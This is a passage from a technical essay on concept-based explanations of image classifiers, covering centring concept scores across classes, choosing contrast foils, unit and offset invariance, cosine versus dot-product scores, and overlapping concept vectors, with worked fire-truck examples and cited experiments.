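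These experiments are good evidence that concepts with high scores can mislead the classifier. But they tested only a few top-ranked concepts, so they cannot show that the minimum ranks concepts better than the average or a foil would.

The other tests compare whole methods. One uses Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Methods are usually scored by their accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. CLIP scored 35.2% without further training. It scored 50.3% when the researchers added BEE's concepts to the text prompts, so that the prompts described each kind of bird in both settings.

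In a harder test, they removed all waterbirds on land and all landbirds on water from the training data. They then added a penalty to the training loss, which for each concept on BEE's list is proportional to

sum over classes k of (w_k·t_j − average of w_m·t_j over all classes m)²

The terms in brackets are the centred scores, so BEE subtracts the minimum score to find concepts but the average score to suppress them. The two are compatible, because a concept whose centred scores are all zero has the same score in every class, so its scores above the minimum are also zero.

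| Training | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% |
| GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high error | 38.9% |
| Penalty on random concepts unrelated to the classes | 46.6% |
| Penalty on concepts from a rival method | 50.4% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% |

The choice of concepts matters here, since random ones helped much less. The penalty also raised the worst group's score from 18.6% to 31.3% on a collection of online comments, but only from 9.6% to 10.4% on recognising blond hair, which is within the variation between runs.

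The experiments in the appendix vary several parts of BEE, including the threshold, the language model and the use of negative concepts. For example, replacing the threshold with a fixed list of 30 concepts lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 46.3%. The experiments do not vary the subtraction of the minimum. Comparing it with subtracting the foil or the average would require a task with many classes, because with only two classes, as in Waterbirds, all three rank the concepts that favour a class in the same order.

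### Explaining the margin between two classes

Similar classes tend to get similar explanations. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, the example images that explained "Alaskan malamute" looked almost the same as those for "Siberian husky". When the researchers fed the malamute examples to the network as one combined picture, it gave "malamute" a probability of only 14%, less than "Eskimo dog". They trained a small linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for the two breeds and used it to choose new examples, which raised the probability of "malamute" to 50%.

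Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, read the comparison from the network's own head. They explain the margin, which is the logit of a target class a minus the logit of a foil b. The margin equals log(p_a / p_b), so a common shift does not affect it. They extract ten concepts from pictures of the target class with non-negative matrix factorisation and apply integrated gradients, starting from a baseline with no concepts. In a linear head, the contribution of concept j then comes to

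u_j × (w_a·v_j − w_b·v_j)

which is the activation times the difference between the two classes' concept scores. For the fire truck on the wet road, with activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the contributions against "ambulance" are 0, 2 and 0, and they add up to the margin of 2. Against "canoe" they are 6, 2.5 and −1.2, which add up to 7.3. In this respect a fixed foil is easier to work with than a probability, since the contributions account for the whole margin and not just for small changes.

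The main example is "beagle" against "English foxhound", two breeds that a ResNet-50 network often confuses. One of the concepts extracted from beagle pictures counted strongly for the foxhound. Another was important for recognising beagles but did little to distinguish the two breeds. An ordinary ranking for "beagle" would list both concepts as important without showing which breed they favour.

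Visser and colleagues also split each contribution into a target part and a foil part:

P_j = u_j (w_a·v_j) and Q_j = −u_j (w_b·v_j)

A concept is shared evidence if it raises both logits, one-sided if it affects only one, and directly contrastive if it raises the target's logit and lowers the foil's. When the beagle was compared with the foxhound, several important concepts had a large P and a large Q that partly cancelled. The researchers interpret these concepts as evidence for hounds or dogs in general. More of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle when the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

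However, only the sum of P and Q is invariant. A common shift adds some amount to P and subtracts the same amount from Q, so it can turn one kind of evidence into another without changing the predictions. For example, suppose "firefighter" has an activation of 1 and scores of 6 for "fire truck" and 2 for "ambulance". Then P = 6 and Q = −2, which is shared evidence. Subtracting 2 from every class's score gives P = 4 and Q = 0, which is one-sided. Subtracting 4 instead gives P = 2 and Q = 2, which is directly contrastive.

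Centring the scores first makes the split well defined. "Shared" then means that both classes score above the average class, which is a reasonable meaning for two dogs among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The comparison between the foils is well defined even without centring. The target part P is the same against the foxhound and the ridgeback, so any difference between the two explanations comes from Q, and that difference is itself a comparison of two classes.

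To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes and measured how far the margin moved in the expected direction. They removed each concept by subtracting the embedding's component along the concept's vector, so the result did not depend on how well the ten concepts rebuilt the embedding. Removing the concepts chosen by their ranking moved the margin further than removing random concepts or those chosen by the ordinary importance ranking for the target class. The advantage over the ordinary ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the foil.

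Some of this success is expected, because the method ranks concepts by their effect on the margin and the test measures that same effect. Overlapping concept vectors or a poor reconstruction could still have spoiled the ranking, but evidently did not do so completely. The clearer advantage for the foil's concepts also makes sense, because the ordinary ranking ignored the foil and used Sobol indices, which have no sign. The researchers advise caution about the exact size of the scores, since the ten concepts reconstruct the embedding only approximately.

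The researchers also tested whether the top two concepts were specific to the pair by comparing the change in the margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else. For "beagle" against "English foxhound", removing the concepts also considerably changed the contrast between dogs and other classes. The effect became more specific to the pair as the foil became less like a beagle, and they found the same tendency across 12 target classes. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the margin between two classes with similar weights hardly changes whatever is removed. Still, a concept chosen to separate two breeds may have other roles in the network.

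### Choosing the foil

Some foils are more natural than others. Wang and Wang point out that people may want to know why a model did not classify an apple pie as bread pudding, but are unlikely to want to know why it did not choose Greek salad. When a classifier mislabels a picture, the correct class is an obvious foil. For example, if it labels a picture of a peafowl among firemen "fire truck", one would compare "fire truck" with "peafowl" to find out why. When the prediction is correct, the second most likely class is often a good foil.

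Being free to choose the foil also makes it easy to mislead. Suppose a company wants to hide that its classifier recognises fire trucks partly by the road beneath them. It can publish only the comparison with "ambulance", where "road" has a score of 0. A critic who wants to make the same classifier look bad can choose "canoe" and report that "road" matters more than "firefighter". Neither has falsified a number, and checking for common shifts would not expose either. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 foils to search for a convenient ranking, plus mixtures of foils, which are also invariant.

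An unlikely foil can also make the decision look closer than it was. In the picture of the fire truck on the wet road, "canoe" had a probability of 0.06%, but explaining at length why the classifier did not choose it suggests that it might have. Stating the foil's probability next to the scores would prevent this. Fixing the rule for choosing the foil before computing any scores would also make it harder to search for a convenient one.

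The safest option is to publish the centred scores for every class. Subtracting one class's centred score from another's cancels the average, so a reader can compare a class with any foil. For instance, "road" has a centred score of +2 for "fire truck", +2 for "ambulance" and −4 for "canoe". The company's reported 0 is 2 − 2, and the critic's 6 is 2 − (−4).

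## Units, offsets and vector lengths

"Firefighter" has the highest centred score for "fire truck", at 3, and "road" is second, at 2. Each score is the change in the centred logit when the concept's activation rises by one unit, so the ranking depends on the units. Suppose the designers record "firefighter" in percent instead of on a scale from 0 to 1. Its activations become 100 times as large, and dividing its scores by 100 keeps every prediction the same. Its centred score for "fire truck" is then 0.03, far below that of "road".

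### Changing a concept's scale or zero point

A bottleneck head adds up the terms s_kj c_j. If one multiplies the activation of concept j by a positive number a and divides its score in every class by a, the term does not change:

(s_kj / a) × (a c_j) = s_kj c_j

One can also add a constant d to the activation. The term then grows by s_kj d, which is the same for every picture, so the bias can absorb it:

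b'_k = b_k − s_kj d

Both changes preserve the logits, not just the probabilities. Training with binary cross-entropy therefore does not rule them out, although it does rule out a common shift of the logits.

Concepts extracted from embeddings have the same freedom of scale. If x ≈ u_1 v_1 + … + u_r v_r, doubling a concept vector v_j and halving its activation u_j leaves the sum unchanged but doubles the concept score w_k·v_j. In *DCBM* (2024), a bottleneck model whose concept vectors are cluster centres, the activation is the dot product of the embedding and the concept vector, divided by the squared length of the concept vector. Doubling the vector's length therefore halves the activation, and the weight must double to make the same contribution. Since training penalises the absolute size of the weights, the length of a cluster centre can influence which concepts the model keeps.

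The next table shows how both changes affect the concept "firefighter" for a picture that contains a firefighter. On the original scale, the concept's activation has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 0.1.

| Quantity for "fire truck" | 0 = absent, 1 = present | In percent | 1 = absent, 2 = present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred score | 3 | 0.03 | 3 |
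| Score × standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score × activation | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Score × (activation − average) | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 |

The score depends on the unit but not on the zero point. Multiplying it by the activation removes the dependence on the unit but introduces one on the zero point. The other two quantities depend on neither the unit nor the zero point.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, formally require that a feature's units and zero point not affect its attribution. They call this affine scale invariance and illustrate it with a model that uses temperature. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each degree Celsius, and the input to explain is 20 °C. Multiplying the weight by the input gives an attribution of 40. In Fahrenheit, the weight is 1.11 and the temperature is 68, so the product is 75.6. The attributions agree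 only if one subtracts a baseline from the input and converts the baseline to the same units. With a baseline of 0 °C, or 32 °F, both versions give 40.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that shifting the inputs without shifting the baseline can change heat maps. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then constructed a second network that takes the same pictures with every pixel lowered by 1. The second network has the same weights, and its first-layer biases compensate for the shift, so both networks are 98.3% accurate. Maps of the gradient, which corresponds to the concept score, were the same for both. Maps of the gradient times the pixel value differed, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

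Integrated gradients with a black picture as the baseline gave the two networks matching heat maps, because black is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second. This worked only when every pixel shifted by the same amount. When the researchers instead added a checkerboard to every picture, and again adjusted the biases to compensate, the checkerboard appeared in the heat map. A uniform black baseline has the same value at every pixel, so it cannot match a shift that varies between pixels. Subtracting each concept's own average avoids this problem, because the average shifts with the concept.

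### What the average stands for

A baseline is supposed to represent a missing feature, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) warns that neither zero nor the mean is always a good choice. The two hardly differ for "firefighter", whose average activation of 0.01 is close to zero, but they differ more for a common concept. "Water" has a centred score of −2 for "fire truck". If its average activation is 0.3, the mean baseline gives a picture without water a contribution of −2 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.6, so the absence of water counts in favour of "fire truck". With a zero baseline, the contribution is score times activation, which is zero for this picture.

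The +0.6 is a reasonable answer to why this picture got a higher "fire truck" logit than a typical picture, but an odd answer to what the visible things in the picture contributed. A baseline of zero suits the second question only if zero means that the concept is absent. That is true of a concept that people have labelled 0 or 1, but usually not of the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding, which can easily be positive for a picture without the concept.

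For a linear head with independent concepts, the Shapley compositions of Noé and colleagues take this form, so changing the unit or zero point does not affect them, and neither does a common shift.

### Frequent and rare concepts

One can rank concepts for a class in general by multiplying each centred score by the concept's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.4 for "road" and 0.1 for "firefighter", their scores of 2 and 3 become 0.8 and 0.3, so "road" ranks first again.

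If a concept is either present or absent in each picture, and is present in a fraction q of them, its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). A standard deviation of 0.4 corresponds to a concept found in 20% of the pictures, and 0.1 to one found in about 1%. The new ranking reasonably shows which concept accounts for more of the variation in the "fire truck" logit across the data set. Firefighters account for little of it because about 99% of the pictures have none.

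In the remaining 1%, a firefighter can decide the prediction. With the original scores and no biases, a picture with only a road gives "fire truck" and "ambulance" 49.9% each. Adding a firefighter raises "fire truck" to 98.2%. "Road" cannot separate these two classes, although its score is now more than twice that of "firefighter". An audit for spurious correlations ought to find rare concepts that flip the prediction whenever they appear, but multiplying by the standard deviation pushes them down the list.

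The standard deviation also depends on the choice of pictures. Among pictures of fire trucks only, perhaps half show a firefighter and nine in ten show a road. The standard deviations are then 0.5 and 0.3, and the scores become 1.5 for "firefighter" and 0.6 for "road". The ranking reverses again, although the model has not changed.

For concepts that can only be 0 or 1, the unadjusted score is the change in the logit when the concept goes from absent to present. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* ranks such concepts by the absolute value of their weights, and the choice of unit does no harm there. But two concepts with equal weights rank equally even if one is found in half the pictures and the other in a thousandth of them.

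### Standardised activations in bottleneck models

Several current bottleneck models standardise the activations before the class layer. They subtract the average μ_j over the training set and divide by the standard deviation σ_j. If h_kj is the weight that the class layer learns for the standardised concept, then

h_kj × (c_j − μ_j) / σ_j = (h_kj / σ_j) × (c_j − μ_j)

The score in the original units is therefore the learned weight h_kj divided by the standard deviation σ_j. Someone who reads the weights of such a model gets the version that ranks "road" above "firefighter", perhaps without realising it. Dividing by σ_j recovers the other version, but a published list of weights may not include the standard deviations.

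The reason for standardising is often technical. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* does it because GLM-SAGA, the program that trains its sparse class layer, assumes standardised inputs. *VLG-CBM* (2024) also standardises its activations and uses the same program. Both apply a penalty based mostly on the absolute sizes of the weights, which depend on the concepts' units. A concept recorded in percent needs a weight only a hundredth as large as the same concept recorded from 0 to 1, so it is penalised a hundredth as much and the model is more likely to keep it. Standardising first makes the selection independent of the units.

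*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* goes further and uses the standardised activations in its explanations. A concept's contribution to a class is h_kj times its standardised activation, and the model standardises new pictures with the averages and standard deviations from training. Changing the unit or zero point does not affect these contributions, but a common shift across classes does. A softmax head therefore needs centring across classes as well as standardising.

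Multiplying by a concept's standard deviation and subtracting the average over classes can be done in either order, because the standard deviation is the same for every class. The order does matter when dividing by a quantity that differs from class to class.

### Dot product and cosine

When a concept score is a dot product, it is the product of three numbers:

w_k·v_j = |w_k| × |v_j| × cos θ

where |w_k| and |v_j| are the lengths of the class weights and the concept vector, and θ is the angle between them. Many researchers keep only the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

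Dividing by the length of the concept vector makes one unit of activation equal to a step of length one along that vector in embedding space. This convention is reasonable, but unlike dividing by the standard deviation, it ignores how much the embeddings of real pictures vary in that direction.

Dividing by the length of the class weights does not change the ranking of concepts within a class, since it divides every concept's score by the same number. It does change comparisons between classes, and it can change the predictions if the rescaled weights are also used to classify. In the example with "fire truck" at (1, 1) and "peafowl" at (0, 1), a picture with the embedding (1, 3) has logits of 4 and 3. Dividing the weights by their lengths, 1.41 and 1, turns these into 2.83 and 3, and the prediction changes from "fire truck" to "peafowl". In the five networks of Méndez and colleagues, ignoring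 lengths and biases lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so trained ImageNet heads may have class weights of similar length, though this has to be checked for each head.

A less obvious problem is that cosines depend on a common shift in a way that subtracting the average afterwards cannot repair. The shift by (0.3, −0.4) is perpendicular to "firefighter", so it leaves all the dot products with "firefighter" unchanged. The cosines do change, because the shift changes the lengths of the class weights:

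| Score for "firefighter" | Fire truck | Peafowl | Lobster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, original or shifted weights | 1.40 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Cosine, original weights | 0.99 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Cosine, shifted weights | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.42 |
| Cosine after centring, original or shifted weights | 0.99 | 0.18 | −0.78 |

With the shifted weights, "firefighter" seems almost as closely related to "peafowl" as to "fire truck". Centring those cosines gives "fire truck" 0.49, while centring the cosines of the original weights gives 0.66. The results differ because each cosine is divided by the length of that class's weight vector, so the shift no longer adds the same amount to every class. Subtracting the average class weights before computing the cosines gives the numbers in the last row for both sets of weights.

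### When cosines are arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a related objection to cosines in general. It studies models, such as film recommenders, that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying each entry of the item vectors by its own factor, and dividing the same entry of the user vectors by that factor, leaves the predictions unchanged but can give the cosine between two items almost any value.

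In reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the argument for models whose training does not fix the lengths of their vectors. It adds that normalising these vectors after training does not solve the problem. Stretching some of the entries changes the direction of most vectors, and dividing by the length does not restore it, so the cosines still depend on whatever stretching the training happened to produce. When the training itself fixes every vector at length one, as in CLIP, stretching would break that constraint, so the cosines are well defined.

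In CLIP's own space, the cosine and the dot product of two normalised embeddings are equal. In an ordinary softmax classifier, as with the film recommender, one can stretch the dimensions of the embedding and compensate in the class weights. If the concept vector is stretched along with the embeddings, a concept score computed as its dot product with the class weights stays the same, but one computed as their cosine does not. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, confirmed on two small trained networks that such changes alter the cosines between embeddings, and their nearest neighbours, while every prediction stays the same.

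For an ordinary head, the dot product is therefore the safer basis for a concept score. It is also the only one of the two whose scores add up to the logit.

### Fixing the lengths during training

Training with fixed lengths would make the cosines meaningful, but it may damage the classifier. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested this on CUB, the collection of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used. An ordinary bottleneck model scores each concept by the dot product of the image embedding and a weight vector for the concept. The researchers trained four versions of such a model, with one, both or neither of these vectors fixed at length one:

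| Fixed at length one | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.8% | 39.8% |
| Concept weights | 83.6% | 40.4% |
| Image embedding | 81.2% | 18.3% |
| Both | 81.6% | 3.4% |

The concept predictions were about equally accurate in all four, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. In the unconstrained model, the product of the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variance in the concept scores. Pictures with longer embeddings tended to have more concepts at the extreme of their range. With only the embedding length fixed, the average length of the concept weights grew from 0.98 to 4.30, which partly compensated.

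Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the lengths carry information about the species beyond the angle between picture and concept. The difference between the second and third rows supports this, since fixing the lengths of the concept weights did no harm, while fixing the lengths of the embeddings halved the accuracy. The drop to 3.4% is weaker evidence, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, and a sigmoid turns that range into probabilities between 27% and 73%, so no concept can be clearly present or absent. CLIP avoids this problem by multiplying its cosines by a large constant.

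The same paper's main experiments provide a counterexample, in which a ResNet-50 also scored concepts by cosine alone. A linear probe trained on those scores identified the species in 72.1% of the pictures when each concept had its own image vector, and in 64.7% when all concepts shared one. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the first experiment, because the network, cropping and training all differed. But they show that a model can discard the lengths and still keep most of the information needed to tell the species apart.

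All of these lengths belong to the step from picture to concept. The experiment did not alter the class weights, and it trained each version from scratch. Its result is therefore a reason to be careful when building a classifier on cosines, but it has little bearing on using cosines only to describe a classifier that is left unchanged.

### Centring embeddings over a data set

Researchers who work with CLIP often say they "centre" their vectors, but they usually don't mean centring across classes. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, so even a picture and its own caption are some distance apart. This separation is called the modality gap. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) averages the text embeddings of several captions to obtain a concept vector. Because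 of the gap, it then mean-centres the image embeddings and the concept embeddings, and uses the cosine between them as the concept activation.

If x̄ is the average image embedding, centring the images changes a dot-product activation to

(x − x̄)·t_j = x·t_j − x̄·t_j

The last term is the average activation of concept j over the images. Centring the images therefore sets the concept's zero point at its average, so a positive activation is one above the average. Because the average is taken over images rather than classes, centring doesn't change the class weights. A common shift in those weights therefore affects the concept scores as much as before.

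Centring can also change the classifier itself. CLIP's class weights are text embeddings, and subtracting their average doesn't change any predictions. But subtracting x̄ from the image embeddings lowers the score of class k by w_k·x̄, which differs from class to class. An ordinary head could add this amount back through its biases, but CLIP's classifier has no biases.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied this effect in a method that closes the gap by moving the two groups towards each other. With g for the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, the method subtracts αg from every image and adds αg to every class. Before any normalisation, the score becomes

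(x − αg)·(w_k + αg) = x·w_k + α x·g − α g·w_k − α² |g|²

The second and fourth terms are the same for every class. Only the third, −α g·w_k, differs between classes, and it favours the classes whose text embeddings point away from g.

On ten data sets, a small correction often improved accuracy. At α = 0.5, where the two averages coincide before normalisation, accuracy was on average 15.1 percentage points lower than without correction. The predictions were concentrated in a few classes, a failure that Sato and colleagues call prediction-level hubness. In all ten data sets, the classes that the third term favours tended to receive the most predictions. In the setting with the lowest accuracy, the five most common wrong answers accounted for an average of 67.2% of the pictures that had changed from right to wrong. Subtracting the third term usually recovered part of the lost accuracy.

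They then centred the images and the class embeddings separately after the correction. Centring removes any vector common to a whole group, so it cancelled nearly all of the correction. The cancellation was not exact because the procedure normalises every embedding between the two steps, and normalising and centring do not commute. As α ran from −0.5 to 0.5, accuracy varied by 18.5 points on average without centring and by 0.2 points with it.

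Centring alone had a larger effect. With prompts written for each data set, such as "a satellite photo of" followed by the class name, it changed CLIP's accuracy by between −4.2 points on Flowers102, a collection of flower species, and +4.1 points on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. With the generic prompt "a photo of", the gain on EuroSAT was 15.3 points. Even where accuracy improves, the centred model is a different classifier, and an explanation computed from its class embeddings describes that classifier, not the original CLIP. Centring the embeddings only to measure the concepts, and leaving the class scores unchanged, avoids this problem.

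### Which corrections survive which changes

For a softmax head, a safe order is to subtract the average over classes first, then adjust for scale or length, and take absolute values or discard negative numbers last. The final table lists which changes leave each quantity unaltered. "Corrected score" means a concept score minus the average, the minimum, the median or the score of a foil, which all behave alike here. A change of scale means multiplication by a positive number.

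Two quantities can both be unaffected by all three changes and still rank concepts differently. In a picture that shows both a road and a firefighter, multiplying the corrected score by the activation's distance from its average gives 1.6 for "road" and 2.97 for "firefighter", while multiplying it by the standard deviation gives 0.8 and 0.3. The first calculation ranks the concepts for this picture, and the second ranks them for the whole data set.

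| Quantity | Common shift | Concept scale | Concept offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | No | No | Yes |
| Concept score × standard deviation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concept score × activation | No | Yes | No |
| Concept score × (activation − average) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrected score × standard deviation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected score × activation | Yes | Yes | No |
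| Corrected score × (activation − average) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine of class weights and concept vector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same cosine after centring the class weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

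## Overlapping concepts and the choice of concept vector

Suppose a bottleneck model has both "firefighter" and "fireman" on its list of concepts, and the two have the same activation c in every picture. Together they add

s_1 c + s_2 c = (s_1 + s_2) c

to the logit of "fire truck", so only the sum of their scores affects the predictions. The scores could be (4, 0), (2, 2) or (10, −6), and every logit would be the same. With (4, 0), "fireman" seems irrelevant. With (2, 2), it matters as much as "firefighter", and with (10, −6), it seems to count heavily against a fire truck.

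Subtracting the average over classes doesn't help, because weight can move between the two concepts in one class without moving in the others. If both concepts have a score of zero for "canoe", the only other class, subtracting the average turns (4, 0) into (2, 0) and (10, −6) into (5, −3). Training with binary cross-entropy doesn't help either, since the logits themselves are the same.

The problem arises whenever the activations are linearly dependent, which means that some weighted sum of them is zero in every picture:

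n_1 c_1 + n_2 c_2 + … + n_r c_r = 0

Adding any multiple of the numbers n_j to a class's concept scores then leaves its logits unchanged. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) points out that in ordinary linear regression with linearly dependent predictors, at least one predictor has a positive coefficient in one least-squares solution and a negative coefficient in another.

### What training and penalties choose

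Without a penalty on the weights, the random start decides how duplicates share the weight. Equal activations give both weights equal gradients, so gradient descent and Adam change them by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them never changes. A penalty does choose between the solutions:

| Scores | L1 penalty (sum of absolute values) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
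| (4, 0) | 4 | 16 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 8 |
| (10, −6) | 16 | 136 |

The L2 penalty selects (2, 2). The L1 penalty rules out (10, −6), but it has the same value for (4, 0), (2, 2) and every other split without opposite signs, as Kempe and Rosenberg (2019) show in their course notes. In a small regression with two identical variables, Breheny finds infinitely many L1 solutions but only one for the elastic net, which always gives the two variables equal weights. Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced the elastic net in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* and found that it tends to keep or drop strongly correlated variables together.

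Exact ties are rare when activations can take any value, so the L1 solution is then normally unique, but tiny differences in activation can determine it. If the activation of "fireman" is always 1% larger than that of "firefighter", L1 puts all the weight on "fireman", because a weight of 3.96 on "fireman" has the same effect as a weight of 4 on "firefighter". L2 gives "fireman" a weight of 2.00 and "firefighter" 1.98.

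Equal splitting also has a drawback, because adding a duplicate concept can change the ranking. In the fire-truck example, the centred scores were 3 for "firefighter" and 2 for "road". If the designers add "fireman" to the list, an L2 penalty splits the 3 into 1.5 and 1.5, and "road" becomes the top concept. Adding up the scores of duplicates before ranking avoids this, but someone has to identify the duplicates first.

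### More concepts than dimensions

A long enough list of concepts creates linear dependence even without synonyms. If the activations are dot products x·t_j and the embedding has d numbers, at most d of the concept vectors can be linearly independent. With m > d concepts, there are at least m − d independent ways to shift weight between concepts within each class without changing the class's score.

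The running example has a two-dimensional embedding, and its vector for "red", (1, 0), equals 0.8 times "firefighter" minus 0.6 times "feathers". With all three concepts on the list, one can write the class weights of "fire truck", (1, 1), in infinitely many ways:

| Solution | Firefighter | Feathers | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 penalty | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Smallest L2 penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
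| Without "firefighter" | 0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Without "feathers" | 1.67 | 0 | −0.33 |

All four rows give the same logit for every picture.

Tan and colleagues mention an earlier bottleneck model, LaBO, that needs about 10,000 concepts for 200 classes. If the embedding has 768 numbers, there are at least 9,232 independent ways to shift weight among those concepts without changing a given class's score. When Tan and colleagues explained their own bird classifier with five concepts per class instead of three, the coefficients of the original concepts changed.

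They also rebuilt the class weights from random subsets of LaBO's concept list. Accuracy was 64.0% with 8% of the concepts and 80.3% with 10%, close to the full model's 83.3%. Ten per cent is about 1,000 concepts, nearly as many as the 1,024 dimensions of the CLIP embeddings they used. When a list nearly spans the embedding space, it can rebuild the weights almost regardless of which concepts it contains, so high accuracy with a long list is weak evidence that those concepts drive the predictions.

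Dot products with the class weights avoid this problem, but they depend on what the concept vector represents.

### Displacements and detectors

Suppose a second encoder outputs Ax wherever the first outputs x, where A is an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes its effect. The head can compensate by replacing w_k with A⁻ᵀw_k, where A⁻ᵀ is A⁻¹ with its rows and columns exchanged:

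(A⁻ᵀw_k)·(Ax) = w_k·x

Stretching single dimensions, as in the earlier discussion of cosines, is a special case of such an invertible change. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) restates a converse theorem that if two softmax models always give the same probabilities, and their class weights vary enough, their embeddings differ only by such a change. The weights can vary enough only if there are more classes than embedding dimensions. With fewer classes, the embeddings can differ in other ways too.

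A concept vector can be a displacement or a detector. A displacement v is what adding the concept does to an embedding, such as the embedding of a street with a firefighter minus that of the same street without one. A detector u is the list of weights of a linear classifier that recognises the concept. In the second network, the displacement is Av, but the detector is A⁻ᵀu, because it has to compensate for A just as the class weights do. The dot products with the class weights are then

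(A⁻ᵀw_k)·(Av) = w_k·v

(A⁻ᵀw_k)·(A⁻ᵀu) = w_k·(A⁻¹A⁻ᵀu)

The score computed from the displacement is the same in both networks because it is the rise in the logit when the concept appears, which doesn't depend on how the network represents pictures internally. The score computed from the detector generally differs between the two networks.

For example, suppose the second network doubles the second number of every embedding. The class weights of "fire truck" become (1, 0.5). The vector for "feathers" changes from (−0.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, 1.6) if it is a displacement, or to (−0.6, 0.4) if it is a detector.

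| "Feathers" for "fire truck" | Original network | Stretched network |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, displacement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dot product, detector | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Cosine, displacement | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Cosine, detector | 0.14 | −0.50 |

Centring does not correct the detector's score, which goes from 0.13 to −0.27. Splitting the class weights into detectors works if the split leaves no remainder, because the class weights are themselves detectors and change in the same way.

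Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that the only rule that converts detectors into displacements consistently under all invertible changes is the one that turns every detector into zero. A useful conversion requires an inner product, which is a choice of how to measure lengths and angles. The distinction also matters for steering, in which researchers change a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that adding Av in the changed network has exactly the same effect as adding v in the original, although the two vectors point in different directions.

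For language models, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proposal to choose the inner product so that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular vectors. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that this choice links the vectors that measure a concept to those that change it. Yao and colleagues cite the objection that vectors in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular anyway, so right angles may reveal little about what the model learned.

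Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a user has one particular network, whose coordinates are a fact about it. But they add that anyone who attributes a property of one set of weights to more than the training run that produced them must first show that the property is stable across runs.

### How far cosines move

Cain inserted an invertible matrix into two networks and compensated for it in the head. The cosines between embeddings changed by 0.133 on average in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.050 in a small network for CIFAR-10. In both, the overlap between each picture's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change (shared neighbours divided by all the different neighbours across both sets) was about 0.72. Cain describes this as 28% of the neighbours changing, but it corresponds to keeping about 8.4 of the ten.

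The effect grows with the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, the matrix is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and cosines don't change. At 20, they changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of the CIFAR-10 pictures got a different nearest neighbour. The matrices were artificial, so these numbers show how much equivalent networks could differ, not how much two ordinary training runs do. The cosines were also between pictures, not between class weights and concepts.

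One way to fix the coordinates is whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. This leaves only rotations free and makes cosines well defined. Before whitening, the variance in the digits network ranged from 0.015 in one direction to 36.6 in another. Whitened cosines still depend on the pictures used to measure the variance.

### Why detectors pick up unrelated signals

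Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of pictures with and without the concept, and use its weights as the concept vector. This vector is a detector, but their method uses it as a displacement, measuring how the logit changes along it.

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, (f + b, b), where f is 1 if the picture contains a firefighter and 0 otherwise, and b is the picture's brightness. Adding a firefighter moves the embedding by (1, 0). The best detector of firefighters is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the brightness and leaves f. Suppose also that the class "swan" has weights (0, 1), so its score depends only on brightness. Using the displacement (1, 0) as the concept vector gives "firefighter" an attribution of 0 for "swan", which is correct, while using the detector gives −1.

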